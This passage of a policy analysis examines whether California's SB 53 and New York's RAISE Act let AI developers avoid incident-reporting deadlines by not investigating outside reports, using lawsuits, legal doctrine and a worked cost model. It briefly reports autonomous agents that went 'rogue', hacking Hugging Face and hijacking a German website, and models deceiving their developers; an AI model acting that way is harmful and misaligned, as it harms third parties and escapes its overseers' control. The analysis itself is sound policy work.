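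The letter is OpenAI's own account, and others dispute how the company reached its decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The lawsuit alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The province's attorney general also said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without that history, outsiders can't judge how clear the warning signs were.

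Neither state's 24-hour duty would have required a call in June 2025, even if both laws had been in force. There had been no earlier incident, and a shooting by a person with guns doesn't fit the definition of catastrophic risk. The lawsuit relies instead on a duty to warn under general California law. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet applied that duty to an AI company. If the court recognises such a duty, it could require a developer to warn the police about a planned first attack.

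## Whether the laws reward a developer for not looking

OpenAI had to decide what to do about the Tumbler Ridge account because its own monitoring had flagged the conversations. A company that didn't monitor conversations would not have faced that decision. The state reporting deadlines raise the same problem, because when they start depends on what a developer discovers, determines or learns. A developer can postpone them by investigating slowly, closing reports without reading them, narrowing its bug bounty so that fewer reports arrive, or not searching its logs.

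| What the developer does | Likely effect in California | Likely effect in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates slowly | Postpones the deadline until someone establishes that the incident happened | Postpones it only until the facts support a reasonable belief |
| Closes a report unread | Postpones it, unless someone whose knowledge counts has read the report | The same |
| Narrows its bounty | May stop the report from arriving | The same |
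| Doesn't search its logs | Postpones it | Postpones it, unless the report itself contains enough evidence |

The Friday jailbreak gives a company little reason to avoid looking. On the narrow view, a confirmed bypass isn't an incident, so an engineer can test it without starting a deadline. A company is more likely to be tempted when it gets a message like the journalist's email in Report B, which alleged that the model had helped with a real attack. In that case, the company learned that the allegation was true by searching its logs.

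Courts can treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court did so when a company believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That test would cover a manager who reads the journalist's email, recognises the January jailbreak and tells the engineers to stay out of the logs. It wouldn't cover a developer that missed the email because its inbox was understaffed, since the Court held that recklessness and negligence are not enough. State courts don't have to apply this test to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. California's attorney general could also point out that the legislature told courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, according to AGORA's copy of the act.

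### Why a duty to disclose can discourage investigation

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) models this problem for a seller that can test its product before selling it. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has found something bad, so the seller tests and publishes the result. If the law makes sellers disclose whatever they find, buyers can take silence to mean that the seller never tested, so not testing may be more profitable.

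*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) finds that mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already have, but that firms gather more information when disclosure is voluntary because they can keep bad news to themselves. This trade-off remains if firms pay only for harm caused by their negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, it gains nothing by hiding a risk, and the two rules work equally well.

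These models only partly fit the AI laws. Incident reports are confidential, so customers can't infer anything from a developer's silence. The downsides of finding an incident are instead legal fees, questions from officials and the chance that the news leaks.

Suppose a large developer receives a vague email alleging that its model helped with an attack. All the figures here are invented:

- There is a 10% chance that the email describes a real critical safety incident.
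- A proper check costs $100,000 and settles the question.
- If the company finds a real incident and reports it, the consequences cost it $2 million.
- If the company doesn't check, there is a 30% chance that the police or a journalist will expose a real incident anyway. The company then bears the same $2 million.

Checking has an expected cost of $300,000, which is the $100,000 check plus a 10% chance of losing $2 million. Not checking has an expected cost of $60,000, because the company loses the $2 million only if the incident is real (a 10% chance) and someone else exposes it (a 30% chance). Not checking would cost less even if the check were free, because finding a real incident makes the $2 million loss certain.

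| Rule or circumstance | Expected cost of checking | Expected cost of not checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline runs from knowledge, with no fine for ignorance | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| $1 million fine for discovering a real incident too late | $300,000 | $90,000 |
| $3 million fine for the same | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| $10 million fine for the same | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Duty to check every credible report, with a $1 million fine and a 30% chance that the state learns of the neglect | $300,000 | $360,000 |
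| No fine, but an undiscovered incident has a 20% chance of leading to a second attack that costs the company $50 million | $300,000 | $1,060,000 |

A fine for late discovery has little effect here because it applies only if the incident is real and comes to light, a 3% chance. The fine would have to exceed $8 million before checking cost the developer less than not checking. A duty to check works with a much smaller fine, since the state can punish the failure to check whether or not the allegation was true.

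Checking costs a developer less than not checking when *C* < *p*(*qF* + *L* − (1 − *q*)*R*). Here *C* is the cost of the check, *p* is the chance that the incident is real, and *q* is the chance that a real incident becomes known without a check. *F* is the fine for late discovery, *R* is the cost of reporting, and *L* is the later loss the developer can expect to avoid by finding a real incident.

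The last row of the table shows how much the incentive to look depends on *L*. A company that expects to pay for a second attack has a strong reason to look, whatever the reporting law requires. But if the email had only a 1% chance of being true, a full check would cost even that company more than it could expect to save, which is a reason to triage reports before investigating them.

### The size and reach of the fines

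California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026). In both states the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is less than one day's sales and $3 million is a little over two days' sales. Both maximums are well below the $8 million in the example. The $10 million maximums in the 2025 versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have exceeded that $8 million if those bills had also penalised late discovery.

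Neither law sets a daily fine for a late incident report, so a company that has missed the deadline may see little extra penalty in waiting another month, though a court could treat a long delay as more severe. But under New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer faces a fine of $1,000 a day for the lesser failing of not registering or not correcting false information in its filing.

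The fines don't apply to smaller frontier developers, even though those companies have the same duty to report. In January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. By that count, xAI had to report but couldn't be fined. xAI may now count as large, because affiliates' revenue is included. California's attorney general might try to pursue a smaller developer under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, since SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

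The fines look weak even against a company that knows about an incident and hides it. In the example, a developer that checks, finds a real incident and stays silent risks the $2 million and a $1 million fine if someone exposes it. Its expected cost is $190,000, less than the $300,000 cost of checking and reporting, so companies that do report must have reasons other than the fines.

### Whistleblowers

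One such reason is that employees may tell the authorities. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law together protect any employee who does so while reasonably believing that the company failed to report an incident. If that protection raised the chance of exposure from 30% to 80%, hiding a known incident would cost $340,000 on average, which is more than reporting it would cost.

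Whistleblower protection makes hiding an incident riskier but does little about failing to look for one, because employees can only expose what somebody at the company knows. If nobody searches the logs, there may be no discovered incident and so no breach of the reporting rule to disclose. A cynical company might respond to the protection by looking less.

SB 53 has a partial remedy for this. Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses. An engineer could use this channel to tell the board that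 the company was ignoring credible allegations of poisonings and that the danger was continuing.

California's protections leave out contractors, so someone at a triage firm who sees a serious message closed unread takes a risk by speaking up. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's general law is broader and covers contractors. The institute also doubts that the $10,000 state fine for retaliation would deter a company with $500 million in revenue. But an employee who sues can win damages, and once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have acted the same way without the report.

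### Frameworks and risk assessments

A large developer's published framework can create a duty to look for incidents, which the reporting sections do not. New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the framework to cover how the company identifies incidents, as California's law does. If a company promises to search its logs within two days of any credible allegation of injury, ignoring such an allegation is itself a violation, and the attorney general wouldn't have to prove that the allegation was true. In the numerical example, this promise would move the company from the first row of the table to the fifth.

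However, the company writes the promise itself and can make it vague, especially in California. If it materially weakens its framework, it must at least publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. If it says publicly that it investigates every credible report while its staff close reports unread, it may be making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena identify a related problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only when it carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. Both states require large developers to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, so a company that assesses less has less to send. Its framework must cover assessing those risks,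 which requires some minimum level of assessment, but again the company decides what that minimum is.

The definition of an incident excludes evaluations, so a developer can test whether its model will deceive it without having to report the result. This removes a reason to avoid testing. The exclusion doesn't cover everyday monitoring, so a developer that monitors less closely is less likely to find a deception it would have to report.

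### Confidentiality and liability

Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for a company, because it can file without immediately alerting its customers, rivals and potential plaintiffs. New York's public-records exemption also covers reports that its office passes to other public bodies. But reporting gives the company no immunity, and neither law stops an attorney general from using a report as a lead.

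Liability for harm gives a company a stronger reason to look, especially if it is liable for what it should have foreseen, because ignorance is then no defence. Bonta's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in led to a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices and accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, described the central claim as a lack of safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

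Liability can also discourage looking. California allows punitive damages against a defendant that consciously disregards a danger, so a company that finds a flaw and doesn't fix it may be worse off than one that never found it. This matches Polinsky and Shavell's result for negligence. The company can avoid this risk by fixing what it finds, and most serious flaws are worth fixing for commercial reasons. Companies already pay outsiders tens of thousands of dollars for universal jailbreaks because they want to hear about them before an attacker uses them.

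### Sending a copy to the state

An outsider can make it harder for a developer to stay ignorant of a jailbreak by also sending the report through the state's public reporting channel. But in both states the office that receives these reports may leave them unread, and neither law entitles the sender to a reply.

A copy filed with DIGIT could be useful later even if DIGIT doesn't read it at the time. Suppose the journalist in Report B emails the company at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 and files the same message with DIGIT five minutes later, including the address the email went to. The company's contractor closes the email unread. In May, the police trace the attack to the company's model, and the company says it has only just found out. DIGIT holds a dated record of what the company received in March, and the attorney general can ask what the company's staff did with the email.

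The copy proves what arrived and when, but not that anyone read it. It would therefore establish the earliest date the company could have known, and the state would have to prove from triage records and staff emails that the company did know. A company that never opened the message could still argue that it learned no facts. It loses that argument if DIGIT reads the copy and writes to one of the contacts the company named when it registered.

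If the threat of a copy raised the chance of exposure from 30% to 90% and supplied the proof of knowledge needed for a $1 million fine, ignoring the email would cost $270,000 on average, nearly as much as checking and reporting.

This route is less useful to a researcher who has only a jailbreak, because there is usually no incident to report. To keep a dangerous technique from leaking, the researcher could replace the jailbreak text with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full message. The hash would not reveal the message, but the researcher could use it later to prove what the message contained.

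### How developers have behaved since January 2026

Public evidence is limited, and little of it concerns outside reports. According to Mission Local, Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first annual summary from Cal OES may not resolve this, since a low incident count could mean that few incidents happened or that few developers looked for them. The attorney general will publish separate yearly figures on whistleblower reports, and several such reports in a year with almost no company filings would be more informative.

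Anthropic's search of its test logs went further than the reporting rules required, though Anthropic began it only after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its private biosafety programme pays for them, so the exclusion isn't good evidence that the company wants to avoid hearing about them.

Other events support the worry. Mission Local relayed a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI also limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. They learned a great deal about what the agents did, but the public learned much less about when people at OpenAI should have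 noticed. After the break-in, KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, and found nobody in Sacramento or Washington who could answer.

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing a model that crossed the framework's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity without the required safeguards. SB 53 makes such a breach punishable, so a developer that promised in its framework to investigate and then didn't could face a similar accusation. But outsiders can make that accusation more easily when the evidence is in a published safety document than when it is in a private inbox.

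### Ways to remove the reward

Supporters describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, and the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others gives government bodies the job of checking companies' claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to do this and relies on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft, as amended in July 2025, would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California State Assembly analysis. An auditor could have sampled closed reports and asked why nobody had searched the logs.

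A duty to inquire would address the problem most directly. The legislature could require developers to make a reasonable inquiry into any credible allegation that a frontier model contributed to death or injury, or deceived its developer. The example suggests that a modest fine would be enough if the state had a fair chance of detecting neglect, which probably requires audits or complaints from the people who send reports. Companies would have to investigate many allegations that prove false, and AI-written reports would add to them, but limiting the duty to allegations of harm or deception would exclude most jailbreak reports. In August, OpenAI asked California to require a different kind of looking, monitoring during training and evaluation, which would find incidents inside the company that no outsider could report.

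**A fixed triage period** would make the duty easier to apply. A law could treat a developer as knowing about an incident three working days after it receives a credible allegation, regardless of what a prompt check would have shown. A company could no longer gain by waiting, and there would be less to dispute in court. But a deadline alone creates the same financial incentives as a fine for late discovery, and a $1 million fine didn't change the company's choice. Three days may also be too short when a hospital or the police hold the evidence, so the rule would have to cover only what the developer can check itself.

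**Protection for prompt, good-faith reports** would lower the cost of finding an incident. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long offered a version of this protection, waiving much of the penalty for companies that find violations through their own audits and disclose them within 21 days. But the cost of looking would remain. In the example, even if prompt reporters paid nothing for reporting, checking would still cost $100,000, compared with $60,000 for waiting until someone else exposed the incident. The state also can't easily waive victims' claims, and should be reluctant to try. Protection would work best alongside a duty to inquire, as a reward for companies that carry out that duty quickly.

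**Periodic aggregate reports** would show whether companies are looking into outside reports. Every quarter, a developer could tell the state how many outside reports alleged harm, how quickly staff read them, how many led to a log search and how many were closed without one. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting and suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem. Counts are easy to produce but also easy to manipulate, for instance by classifying allegations of harm as ordinary complaints, so someone would have to check a sample of the underlying reports.

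New York could require these counts without a new law, because *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) lets DIGIT add reporting requirements. A rule that treats developers as knowing what they failed to check would have a weaker legal basis, because the statute refers to facts the developer has learned. California would probably need legislation for either change.

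If the states widened the definition of an incident to include confirmed universal jailbreaks, the engineer's test in the Friday example would start a deadline, and a company could avoid it by not testing the claim in the researcher's email. A legislature that makes safeguard failures reportable would therefore need to require developers to test credible claims, either beforehand or at the same time.
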